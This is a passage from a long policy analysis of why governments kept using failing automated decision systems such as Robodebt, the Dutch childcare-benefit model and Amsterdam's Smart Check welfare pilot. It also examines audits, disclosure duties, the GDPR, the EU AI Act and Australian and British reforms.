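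The statistics regulator's row is empty because the regulator blamed other things, mainly the task that ministers had set and the lack of outside scrutiny. Leaders also dropped the exam model after four days, sooner than in any other case. All pupils received their A-level results on the same morning, and the government earned nothing from lowering a grade. The Robodebt scheme sent about 20,000 letters a week, mostly to people who did not know one another, and each debt counted towards a budget forecast. These differences may explain why the exam model lasted days and Robodebt lasted years, though the two cases differ in many other ways.

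### Could leaders have understood the system?

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme made 57 recommendations. Thirteen concern government lawyers and legal advice, six the preparation of budget proposals, and five the Ombudsman. Only two deal specifically with automated decision-making, and two more with data-matching. The recommendations are a rough guide to what the Commission thought had gone wrong, and they suggest that incomprehensible technology was not the main problem.

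The University of Adelaide's *A failure of artificial intelligence* (2021) quotes AI researcher Anton van den Hengel: "The problem with Robodebt was the policy, not the technology." He thought the technology had done what the government asked very effectively, but that the government had asked for "something daft". The article also quotes Peter Whiteford, who argued that the outcomes were foreseeable from the start and that the policy was intentional, not the result of mistakes in design or implementation.

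The software had faults of its own. It sometimes deleted income that people had declared, and it could count earnings twice when an employer's name appeared differently in two databases. Nobody had tested the screens on the people who would use them. But even if programmers had fixed all these faults, the scheme would still have averaged people's income and raised false debts.

Henman's *The computer says 'DEBT'* considers separately how well the algorithm served its purpose, how it fitted the principles of public administration, how it affected citizens and what role it played in politics. The political role matters here because a scheme can calculate debts badly and still help a government look tough on welfare.

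Some officials misunderstood the law. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that the branch of Human Services behind the scheme was profoundly ignorant of social security law. Two of its officials, Jason Ryman and Scott Britton, honestly believed that automatic averaging was no different in principle from the older practice of averaging as a last resort. But their department employed lawyers who could have explained the law to them. Deputy Commissioner Kylie Kilgour concluded that if the department had obtained competent independent advice, ministers would very likely not have approved the scheme without new legislation.

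Lack of understanding better explains why leaders carried on with two other systems, OxRec and the Targeted Compliance Framework. No minister could have noticed that OxRec's programmers had swapped two formulas, and Deloitte's specialists could not trace the framework's rules back to the law. Technical difficulty explains why leaders did not see these faults themselves, but not why they failed to ask people who could. They could have requested evidence that the OxRec software gave the same results as the published formula, or a list showing which law each of the framework's rules applied.

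### Reasons not to ask

By January 2017, Human Services had figures showing how often it used averaging, its "last resort". The overview in the Tasmanian Times reports that 76% of the people who had gone through the online system, or 99,404 recipients, had debts based on averaging. The Royal Commission thought the government should have abandoned or drastically revised the scheme at that point, but ministers attacked its critics instead.

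Anyone who questioned the law or the savings forecast was putting a budget measure at risk. To make averaging lawful, parliament would have had to change, retrospectively, the rules under which people had already received benefits. The Royal Commission thought this would certainly have met opposition in parliament and from the public. The savings forecast was doubtful because Human Services had already reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files for each year, and these had probably yielded most of the recoverable money.

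Officials understood this without an order. Every official who gave evidence on the point to the National Anti-Corruption Commission said that Scott Morrison had not told them he wanted to avoid legislation. Kilgour instead blamed a rushed timetable and Malisa Golightly, a deputy head of Human Services, for putting unreasonable pressure on her staff to deliver. Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption* suggests a deeper cause: senior officials on fixed-term contracts fear for their jobs and concentrate on pleasing the minister. That is plausible, but confirming it would require comparing them with officials in secure posts.

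The most detailed academic account comes from Rinta-Kahila, Someh and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic decision-making and system destructiveness*. They analysed 114 public documents, including inquiry reports, news articles and a submission from the staff union, and identified four mechanisms:

- Leaders start with a narrow aim. Robodebt's aims were to save money and crack down on overpayments, and its risk plan listed only the risk of having too few resources.
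- They reduce the role of staff and rely on software too simple for the cases it handles. Human Services planned about 783,000 reviews in 2016–17, up from about 20,000 a year, so a flaw in the method could affect far more people.
- They dismiss the harm because they pay more attention to the results they wanted.
- Campaigners, lawyers and courts eventually create enough pressure to stop the system.

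The dismissal of harm bears most directly on why leaders continued. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues describe it as escalation of commitment, the tendency to keep investing in a failing course of action. By the end of 2018, Human Services was reporting about A$865 million in savings from its income-matching measures. False debts could add to such a total until someone overturned them. Some people found it too stressful to challenge debts they did not believe they owed, so they paid, and their payments made the scheme look successful.

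Human Services responded to criticism between 2017 and 2019 by improving its letters and website and sending some complex cases to staff. These changes made the system easier to use and may have made it easier to defend, but the department kept averaging and still required people to disprove the debt.

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues also draw on research by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who found that people facing a sure loss often prefer to gamble. Suppose a minister would lose 100 units of money and reputation by stopping a scheme now. Carrying on has a 30% chance of no loss, because the critics may give up, and a 70% chance of a loss of 200. The expected loss from carrying on is 0.7 × 200, or 140, so stopping is the better choice, but only carrying on offers a chance of avoiding any loss. Delay can also make the eventual loss larger, since the agency keeps raising debts that it will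 have to refund.

The researchers had no access to the decision-makers and had to infer their thinking from public documents, which weakens this account. They describe leaders as "unable or unwilling" to foresee the harm, but the difference matters a great deal for blame. The Royal Commission, which reported two years later, had evidence the researchers lacked. This evidence showed that officials had held contrary legal advice since 2014 and had misled the Ombudsman about it. Tunnel vision doesn't describe that conduct, though it may describe a minister who had received false assurances.

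The same explanation fits the Dutch childcare case, because the benefits department had to recover the cost of its own checks. It may also fit the Post Office, because admitting that Horizon was unreliable would have cast doubt on every past conviction.

Financial gain is a much weaker explanation for why leaders continued the Targeted Compliance Framework. The framework unlawfully cancelled about 36 payments a month. If each cancellation had saved as much as the government later repaid on average, the total over 27 months would have been about A$1.4 million, which is trivial for a national benefits system. The Dutch probation service also had no financial interest in wrong risk scores.

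### When responsibility is divided

The political theorist Dennis Thompson wrote about the problem of many hands, which *Computer Says No* explains as a group being responsible for an outcome when nobody can work out each member's share. The article distinguishes responsibility, the duty to perform a task, from accountability, the liability for making sure that someone performs it. A minister can usually delegate responsibility but not accountability.

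According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, the Cabinet process that approved Robodebt involved a committee that met for four to six hours at a time over six to eight weeks. Its members worked mainly from the finance department's summaries and usually paid little attention to the full proposals attached to them. They treated the signature of a department's head as a guarantee that officials had identified and explained all the issues. This was probably the only way to get through so many proposals, but it meant that senior decision-makers saw less detail than the officials below them.

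The Royal Commission and Kilgour disagree about what would have happened if Morrison had asked why Social Services no longer thought legislation was needed. The Royal Commission believed that Serena Wilson, a senior Social Services official, would have told him that Human Services had apparently dropped income averaging. Kilgour thought the question would have passed from Morrison to Finn Pratt, the department's head, then to Wilson, and then to Mr Kimber, a more junior official. Kimber had accepted averaging by then, so in Kilgour's view Morrison would have been told that the department now better understood how the scheme complied with the law.

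Kilgour used this as a reason not to blame Morrison. It is also disturbing that a minister could have asked the department a sensible question and been confidently given a wrong answer that several people had handled in good faith. A request to see the written legal advice would have been harder to deflect, since the only advice Social Services had at the time warned against averaging.

The Ombudsman's outside check had a similar weakness, because it relied on an assurance from Social Services. Ministers then relied on the Ombudsman's report. According to a passage quoted in The Canberra Times' *Doubts over robodebt lawfulness should have been obvious*, the Royal Commission thought the Ombudsman should have seriously considered getting advice from the government's solicitors, or at least recommended that Human Services get outside advice. Without such advice, the assurances from Social Services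 and the Ombudsman appeared separate, but both depended on a department that had not established that the scheme was lawful.

Divided responsibility cannot explain all of Robodebt. Wilson misled the Ombudsman, and Mark Withnell misled his colleagues at Social Services. Dividing the work between two departments made Withnell's deception easier, but he still chose to deceive them. The Royal Commission could also say what most of the leading figures had done wrong, which should be impossible in a pure case of many hands. Kilgour then reached different conclusions about four of the six people referred to her, which shows that blame was hard to assign even with more than 40 witnesses.

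The job seekers' system and OxRec are better examples of how errors could survive for years without anyone having to hide them. In the job seekers' system, policy staff and lawyers each relied on the other's knowledge. Nobody was clearly responsible for maintaining OxRec.

Other research blames the opposite condition. Bouwmeester quotes the political scientists Mark Bovens and Paul 't Hart, who traced the biggest policy fiascos to "concentrating authority in too few hands" and to shutting down dissent. Both explanations can be true of Robodebt. Hundreds of people worked on the scheme or dealt with its results, but very few could stop it, and the lawyers and frontline officers who objected were not among them. However, Bouwmeester also cites research which found that giving too many people a veto can raise the risk of a policy disaster.

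The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a related problem, in which the person closest to an automated system may take the blame when it fails, even if they had little control over it. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Sub-postmasters are the clearest example, because they repaid or went to prison over shortfalls that Horizon had wrongly reported. The idea fits the later stages of Robodebt less well, since both official investigations mostly criticised senior people. But while the scheme was running, recipients bore the consequences of its mistakes, so leaders had less reason to stop it.

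### Scandals without a comparison group

All of these reviews began with a known failure or a serious concern, so it is hard to tell which of the causes they name made a difference. Suppose 1,000 public bodies each use an automated system and 20 of the systems fail badly. If reviewers study only those 20 and find that 18 had savings targets, they still can't tell whether the targets contributed to the failures, because they don't know how many of the other 980 had them too.

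| Systems that did not fail | Failure rate with a savings target | Failure rate without one |
|---|---|---|
| 882 of 980 had targets | 18 of 900, or 2% | 2 of 100, or 2% |
| 98 of 980 had targets | 18 of 116, or 16% | 2 of 884, or 0.2% |

Savings targets have no connection with failure in the first row, but in the second, systems with targets fail far more often. The 20 reviews would look the same in both cases because they didn't cover the other 980 systems.

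Reviewers also know how the scheme ended. The Royal Commission's overview called it "not credible" that anyone closely involved could have believed that the proposal no longer included averaging. Kilgour later found that Wilson had apparently believed this for a time, because Human Services had told her department so. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes similar reasoning about Kathryn Campbell. The Royal Commission thought it would have been an extraordinary oversight for someone of her seniority to miss that the proposal was misleading, and concluded that she knew. Kilgour found no corrupt conduct by her. What a competent person should have noticed is weaker evidence of what they knew than a document showing that they noticed it.

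Justice Murphy approved the first Robodebt settlement in 2021. In a passage quoted by the National Anti-Corruption Commission, he said that ministers and senior officials should have known income averaging was unreliable, but that he had little evidence they knew the scheme was unlawful. He thought a "stuff-up" was usually a better explanation than a conspiracy. The later findings against Withnell and Wilson show that this rule can mislead, because incompetence and deliberate deception can occur in the same scheme.

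Leaders can ignore warnings for years even when software is not the source of the error, as two partly comparable cases show. Bouwmeester describes how Norway's welfare agency misapplied European rules from at least 2012 to 2019, wrongly demanding at least 2,400 repayments. At least 80 people were wrongly convicted of fraud. In Ireland, residents of care homes for older people paid unlawful charges for nearly three decades, despite growing doubts about the legal basis. The central mistake in both countries was misreading or misusing the law, but automation can spread the consequences of such mistakes to more people, more quickly.

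### Audits of systems in ordinary use

The Netherlands Court of Audit, the national auditor, has examined government algorithms, including ones that have not caused a scandal. Its first audit, *Understanding algorithms* (2021), concluded that ministers would have to scrutinise complex systems better and that an algorithm does not have to be a black box. The government had no common list of basic requirements for algorithms, so the auditors developed one.

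*An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (Netherlands Court of Audit, 2022) tested nine systems and found that three met all the requirements. One of the three helped decide whether people were medically fit to drive, another matched traffic fines to number plates, and the third checked benefit payments.

The other six failed for different reasons. The police had not checked their crime-forecasting system for bias. The office responsible for identity data could not verify that its software judged passport photographs correctly. Three other bodies, including the benefits department at the centre of the childcare scandal, had weak IT controls. Six of the nine organisations did not know which employees had access to the algorithm and its data.

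A system that failed a requirement did not necessarily harm anyone. The result also can't be used to estimate how many government algorithms have problems, because the auditors chose systems with a large effect on the public or a high risk of misuse. Even in a random sample of nine, three passes would be consistent with a true pass rate anywhere from about 7% to 70%.

The audit is still useful as a comparison. Two of the nine organisations, the identity data office and the migration directorate, had outsourced their algorithms without agreeing who was responsible for what. Unclear ownership also appears in two of the six reviews of known failures. The numbers are tiny and the standards differ, but they give no reason to think that unclear ownership is unusual among systems that have not caused a scandal. Unclear ownership may make errors last longer without being enough to cause a disaster.

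The minister responsible for digital government promised immediate action in response to the Netherlands Court of Audit's *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022). But the court called the reactions of the police and the migration service particularly worrying, because they seemed to conflict with the minister's intentions. Leaders can therefore resist a warning even when it comes from an independent auditor and no scandal has yet put their reputation at stake.

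Leaders may sometimes have good reasons to keep a system running. The auditors found that when the Social Insurance Bank, which pays state pensions, switched off an algorithm that checked applications for personal care budgets, its staff had more manual work and received fewer warnings of possible misuse. Leaders who learn of a fault have to compare the harm of continuing with the harm of stopping. In the Robodebt and childcare cases, they did not make that comparison properly because they focused on the money and largely ignored the effects on people.

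Later Dutch evidence suggests that many systems still lack basic checks. DutchNews' *Government still using discriminatory algorithms to collect data* (2024) reports that the country's data protection authority thought "very little has changed" since the childcare scandal. DutchNews' *Government use of AI unregulated and open to risk* (2024) reports that in October 2024 the national auditor counted 433 AI systems that the government was using or had tested. Only 5% were in the public register of algorithms. Nobody had properly assessed the risks of about half of the 433 systems, so the leaders responsible for them may not yet have been warned of any problems.

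## Which safeguards address these causes?

The official reviews blamed causes as different as untested software, disregarded legal advice and savings targets, so no single safeguard could address all of them. Testing a system before wide use most directly addresses the first cause. In an unusually well-documented case, Amsterdam tested a welfare model on real applications and then dropped it.

### How Amsterdam designed Smart Check

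In 2019 Amsterdam's welfare department began designing Smart Check, a statistical model for choosing which welfare applications to investigate. Caseworkers made that choice at the time, and more than half of the investigations found nothing wrong. An investigation can delay payments, and officials may demand bank records or visit the applicant's home unannounced. The city hoped the model would flag fewer people but find more errors, and it forecast savings of €2.4 million a year. This account comes from Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an investigation by three news organisations that obtained several versions of the model and data on its results.

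The designers avoided some faults of earlier Dutch systems. They used 15 facts about each applicant, such as total assets, previous benefits and the number of addresses on file. They left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can act as a proxy for ethnicity. They chose an "explainable boosting machine", a type of model that shows staff how much each input raised or lowered a score. But they trained it on 3,400 past investigations, so it could still learn any bias in how caseworkers had chosen and judged those cases.

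Amsterdam defined fairness as wrongly flagging people from different groups at similar rates. This is close to the measure ProPublica used for COMPAS.

### What the tests and the pilot found

The team also tested its caseworkers for bias, which organisations rarely do before introducing a model.

| Who or what chose the applications | People wrongly flagged more often |
|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch nationals and women |
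| First model, May 2022 | Non-Dutch nationals and men |
| Adjusted model, before the pilot | No difference between Dutch and non-Dutch nationals |
| Adjusted model, live pilot in 2023 | Dutch nationals and women |

The first model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag an applicant with a non-Western nationality as one with a Western nationality. To correct this, the team reweighted the training data so that non-Western applicants who had made significant errors counted less and Western applicants who had made them counted more. The gap disappeared, and internal tests suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

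In the pilot, the model scored nearly 1,600 real applications while a caseworker reviewed the same ones. It flagged more people than the city had intended, was no better than caseworkers at choosing whom to investigate, and was biased in the opposite direction from the first model. Some of this could be chance. If a model's true rate of wrongly flagging people were 10% in each of two groups of 800 honest applicants, a gap of two percentage points between the observed rates could easily arise by chance. The journalists also found that the model wrongly flagged applicants with children more often, a bias the city had not tested for.

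Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, ended the pilot in November 2023, although some of the team had wanted another year to improve the model. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for advice from Deloitte.

Smart Check had a savings forecast, as Robodebt did, but Amsterdam also judged it on bias and on whether it outperformed caseworkers. The city could stop using it relatively easily because caseworkers were still reviewing the applications. The Merit Protection Commissioner recommended a similar parallel process after the failed promotions at Services Australia. Amsterdam's experience also shows that tests on past data are not enough, since the adjusted model had passed them.

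### The case against starting the pilot

Some critics thought the city should never have tested the model on real applicants. The Participation Council, an advisory group of benefit recipients and advocates, persuaded the city to use fewer inputs and to exclude age. In March 2022 it called for the project to end, arguing that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Smart Check was looking for significant errors, which can include honest mistakes, so the 3% figure doesn't show how many people it could usefully have flagged. The council's objection still raises the question of whether finding such mistakes justifies profiling every applicant.

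Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, objected that correcting bias by nationality could leave bias against smaller groups, such as women with a migration background. A hypothetical example shows how:

| Honest applicants wrongly flagged | Men | Women | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch | 20 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 15% |
| Non-Dutch | 10 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 15% |
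| Total | 15% | 15% | 15% |

The model wrongly flags non-Dutch women twice as often as Dutch women, although tests by nationality alone and by sex alone find no bias. The city could test the four combinations of nationality and sex separately, but each further characteristic divides applicants into smaller groups, until there are too few people in each to compare.

De Zwart also questioned whether a government may use data on past behaviour to judge what people will do in future. That is a political question, which bias tests cannot settle, but the city's elected council learned of the pilot only in the month it was due to begin.

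Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, pointed out that ending it returned applicants to caseworkers whom the city had also found to be biased. Jiahao Chen, an ethical-AI consultant, asked why people hold software to a higher standard than staff. Their criticism is a good reason to correct the caseworkers' bias, but it gives little reason to keep Smart Check, which showed the same bias in the pilot and was no more accurate. The city has repeatedly postponed a report on the caseworkers' bias.

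### What disclosure reveals

Disclosure counters secrecy and can help outsiders find faults that leaders have missed or ignored. In October 2025 the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC) searched the websites of 23 federal agencies that the law permits to automate decisions. OAIC's *Automated decision making and public reporting under the Freedom of Information Act*, published in January 2026, reports that only four said they did so. Nine others mentioned automated decisions without confirming that they used them, ten did not mention them, and none had published a policy on them. Some of the other 19 may have had nothing to disclose, because an agency that is permitted to automate decisions does not necessarily do so.

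Telling people that software makes decisions is only a first step towards letting them check those decisions. The four agencies that disclosed their use of automated decision-making included Services Australia and the health department, both of which have run systems that failed. The health department had a web page about automated processes, but the Ombudsman found that it had not adequately explained its aged-care tool.

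Public registers have similar limits. Smart Check's entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register described its 15 inputs and listed the city's bias analysis as an advantage of the new approach. The pilot then found bias by nationality. According to OxRec's entry, its score did not guide the final assessment, but some probation officers said it did in doubtful cases. These entries were useful for showing what an agency intended or believed, but they were poor evidence of how the systems performed. Most government AI systems were also missing from the register when the Dutch national auditor checked in 2024.

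Outsiders can learn much more by testing a system themselves. Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes (2025) describe how a request to Rotterdam's administration let journalists test the city's welfare fraud model on anonymised data. According to the Pulitzer Center, the journalists found bias against women, parents and people whose first language was not Dutch.

Disclosure also has drawbacks. In its response to the OAIC's proposed guidance, Australia's Department of Education asked that any extra administrative burden be "appropriate and well-targeted". That is reasonable, because a list of every online calculator could make the important systems hard to find. Cobbe and colleagues warn that too much information can make a system opaque. They propose keeping records of each stage, from commissioning a system to investigating its effects, and giving each overseer the information it needs. Such records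 could have helped the Dutch committee that tried to reconstruct the childcare model, but they are less useful when officials avoid putting bad news in writing.

From 10 December 2026, Australian privacy law will require agencies and many businesses to describe certain automated decisions in their privacy policies. The duty covers decisions that use someone's personal information and could significantly affect their rights or interests. Mondaq's *Decisions In The Dark No More* explains that it applies if a program makes the decision or does something "substantially and directly related" to making it. The duty therefore covers programs that follow simple rules as well as AI.

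Under this duty, job applicants could learn that an employer uses software to screen them, which many apparently do not know. However, IDM's *OAIC Opens Seeks Input on Automated Decision-Making* (2026) reports that organisations do not have to disclose commercially confidential information. A general description would not have revealed OxRec's swapped formulas or told rejected applicants why they failed. Organisations may also not comply, as New York City's experience with its hiring-audit law suggests.

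### Why organisations abandon algorithms

*The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) examines 40 algorithms that critics wanted organisations to abandon. Organisations had abandoned 24 of them in at least one place, usually by choice rather than because a court or new law required it.

Press coverage often came shortly before the decision to stop using a system. Oregon had spent four years on a pilot to predict child maltreatment, and decided to stop it two weeks after an Associated Press story. The Dutch government told DUO to stop using its student-grant profile, which it had used for more than a decade, when journalists exposed it. Publicity can end a system quickly, but journalists may take years to find one.

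Courts can force an unwilling organisation to stop using an algorithm, but Johnson and colleagues found that this took much longer, often several years. After an algorithm cut people's home-care budgets in Idaho, their lawyers spent 2,000 hours on the case and more than $40,000 on experts, and won back the original budgets. In Arkansas, three people shared a $460,000 settlement over a similar algorithm, while hundreds of others received nothing. Most organisations that abandoned an algorithm did not revisit the decisions it had already influenced.

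Early notice gives critics time to test a system before it harms anyone. Missouri published its plans for a home-care algorithm before using it. Legal aid groups, researchers and nurses then completed assessments for 1,200 patients to estimate how the algorithm would affect them.

The study probably understates the role of internal tests. It covers algorithms that had attracted public criticism and relies on public documents, but an organisation that drops a model after its own tests may never announce it. The public learned of Amazon's résumé model only from a journalist, more than a year after Amazon abandoned it. For the same reason, 24 out of 40 is not the rate at which organisations abandon harmful algorithms.

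### Decisions made solely by software

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions are decisions based on explicit consent, necessary for a contract, or authorised by a law with suitable safeguards. An organisation that relies on consent or a contract must let the person ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the result.

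Article 22 applies to simple rules as well as AI, so it would have covered Michigan's automatic fraud findings, and probably many Robodebt debts, if those systems had operated in the EU. But the exception for decisions authorised by law could have weakened this protection. Australian social security law has allowed computers to make decisions since 2001, so a court might have had to decide whether Robodebt's safeguards were adequate.

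The main gap concerned scores that one organisation calculates and another uses. In the SCHUFA case, a bank refused a German applicant a loan after SCHUFA, a credit agency, gave them a poor score. SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Without this ruling, SCHUFA could deny having made a decision, and the bank could say it did not know how the score was calculated.

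This reasoning could apply to companies that score job applicants. In the EU, a vendor in Workday's position could be directly responsible if employers relied heavily on its scores, even without proof that it was the employers' agent. The applicant would still need evidence of how recruiters used the scores, which is also a difficulty in the American lawsuit.

In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* that a person can demand an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles behind an automated decision. A company that claims a trade secret must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. These rules would have helped Houston's teachers more than a general description of their rating model.

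Article 22 of the GDPR does not require an organisation to test accuracy. It also would not have applied to the Horizon case, because people decided whom to prosecute, even though the Post Office's software produced the false accounts.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates "high-risk" AI in fields such as recruitment, education, public benefits and law enforcement. Providers must manage risks, check the quality of their data, keep technical documentation and test accuracy. Organisations that use the systems must monitor them and assign competent people to oversee them. This oversight works best when those people have information that the software lacks. Most public bodies must also assess the effects on fundamental rights before first using such a system.

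These duties do not apply yet. They were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation in force since 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the fields above. The stated reasons were that technical standards and national regulators were not ready. Systems already in use by December 2027 are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A private employer could therefore keep using an older hiring tool indefinitely, and the exemption may discourage vendors from redesigning such tools.

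The Act also defines AI in a way that excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people. If the duties had applied at the time and place of each failure, they would probably have covered about half of these systems:

| System | Probably covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | No | Officials wrote the averaging rule |
| Australia's aged-care tool | No | Experts set the scores |
| DUO's student checks | No | Staff applied three written criteria |
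| Horizon | No | It was accounting software |
| Dutch childcare-benefit model | Yes | It used statistics to score benefit claims |
| Workday's disputed tools | Yes, if they use AI as alleged | They sort or rank job applicants |
| Facial recognition by police | Yes | It identifies people from biometric data |
| OxRec | Uncertain | Its weights came from data but stayed fixed |

The Act can cover a system without preventing the harm it causes. Accuracy tests and a rights assessment could have exposed the childcare model's use of nationality, but they would not have changed the all-or-nothing recovery rule. In facial recognition cases, the Act will forbid police from making a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on a match, though a detective could still add a photo line-up as weak confirmation.

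The 2026 amendment also makes it easier to test for bias. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains that more organisations may now process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. An organisation cannot easily measure ethnic bias without data on ethnicity. The provision permits bias tests but does not require them.

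### Britain's 2025 changes

Britain kept Article 22 after leaving the EU, then replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The new rules took effect in February 2026. Organisations may now make most significant decisions by software alone, without relying on one of the old exceptions. They must tell the person about the decision and let them respond, ask for human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity.

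A decision counts as solely automated if no human had "meaningful involvement" in it. This definition could cover decisions by an official who approves every recommendation without examining it. It would probably not cover the current trial of Universal Credit reviews if staff examine each claim properly, and it would not have covered Horizon.

The new British rules rely heavily on people responding after a decision, which is a serious weakness in welfare cases. Many people did not reply to Robodebt's letters, the Dutch benefits department's requests or Michigan's questionnaires, in some cases because they never saw them. A right to contest would have helped some, but many would have missed the chance. It would also have done little for English pupils with calculated exam grades, who had no exam scripts to re-mark.

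### Australia's planned framework

On 20 July 2026 the Australian government asked the Attorney-General to develop a framework for automated decisions by federal agencies. The Robodebt Royal Commission had recommended considering such a law three years earlier. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reports that the aim is "fair, accurate and transparent" decisions. According to a Russian news report, *Австралия начала регулировать «цифровых чиновников»* (2026), the government had not decided which systems the framework would cover, whether it would bind contractors, how appeals would work or who would enforce it.

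Waiting for general rules has already delayed narrower ones, the employment department's Digital Protections Framework for job seekers.

Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced a more detailed proposal on 7 September 2026. According to a machine-written summary in OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), her bill would generally ban automating discretionary judgements. It would also require risk assessments and explanations, a human override for high-risk systems, a public register, and audits by the Commonwealth Ombudsman.

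The bill's ban on automating discretion targets the kind of error that led to the unlawful cancellation of 964 job seekers' payments, although someone would still have had to notice that the 2022 amendment had created a discretion. The override could have let aged-care assessors correct a wrong funding level, if the law classed their tool as high-risk. By contrast, iTnews reports that the government's 2026 bill on disability insurance would let computers make "evaluative determinations", which include exercising discretion.

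Chaney's bill would also prohibit unlawful automation, but Robodebt was already unlawful, and its officials had a written warning before it began. The proposed audits could add more protection if the Ombudsman could demand all legal advice and obtain independent advice, rather than rely on the department's assurance as it did in 2017.

None of these laws removes the financial pressure that the Robodebt and Dutch childcare inquiries described. Finance ministries could count recovered money as a saving only after the appeal period ends, and subtract any later refunds. This alone would not have stopped either scheme, especially when people paid incorrect debts without appealing. But disputed debts would no longer have made a scheme look successful.
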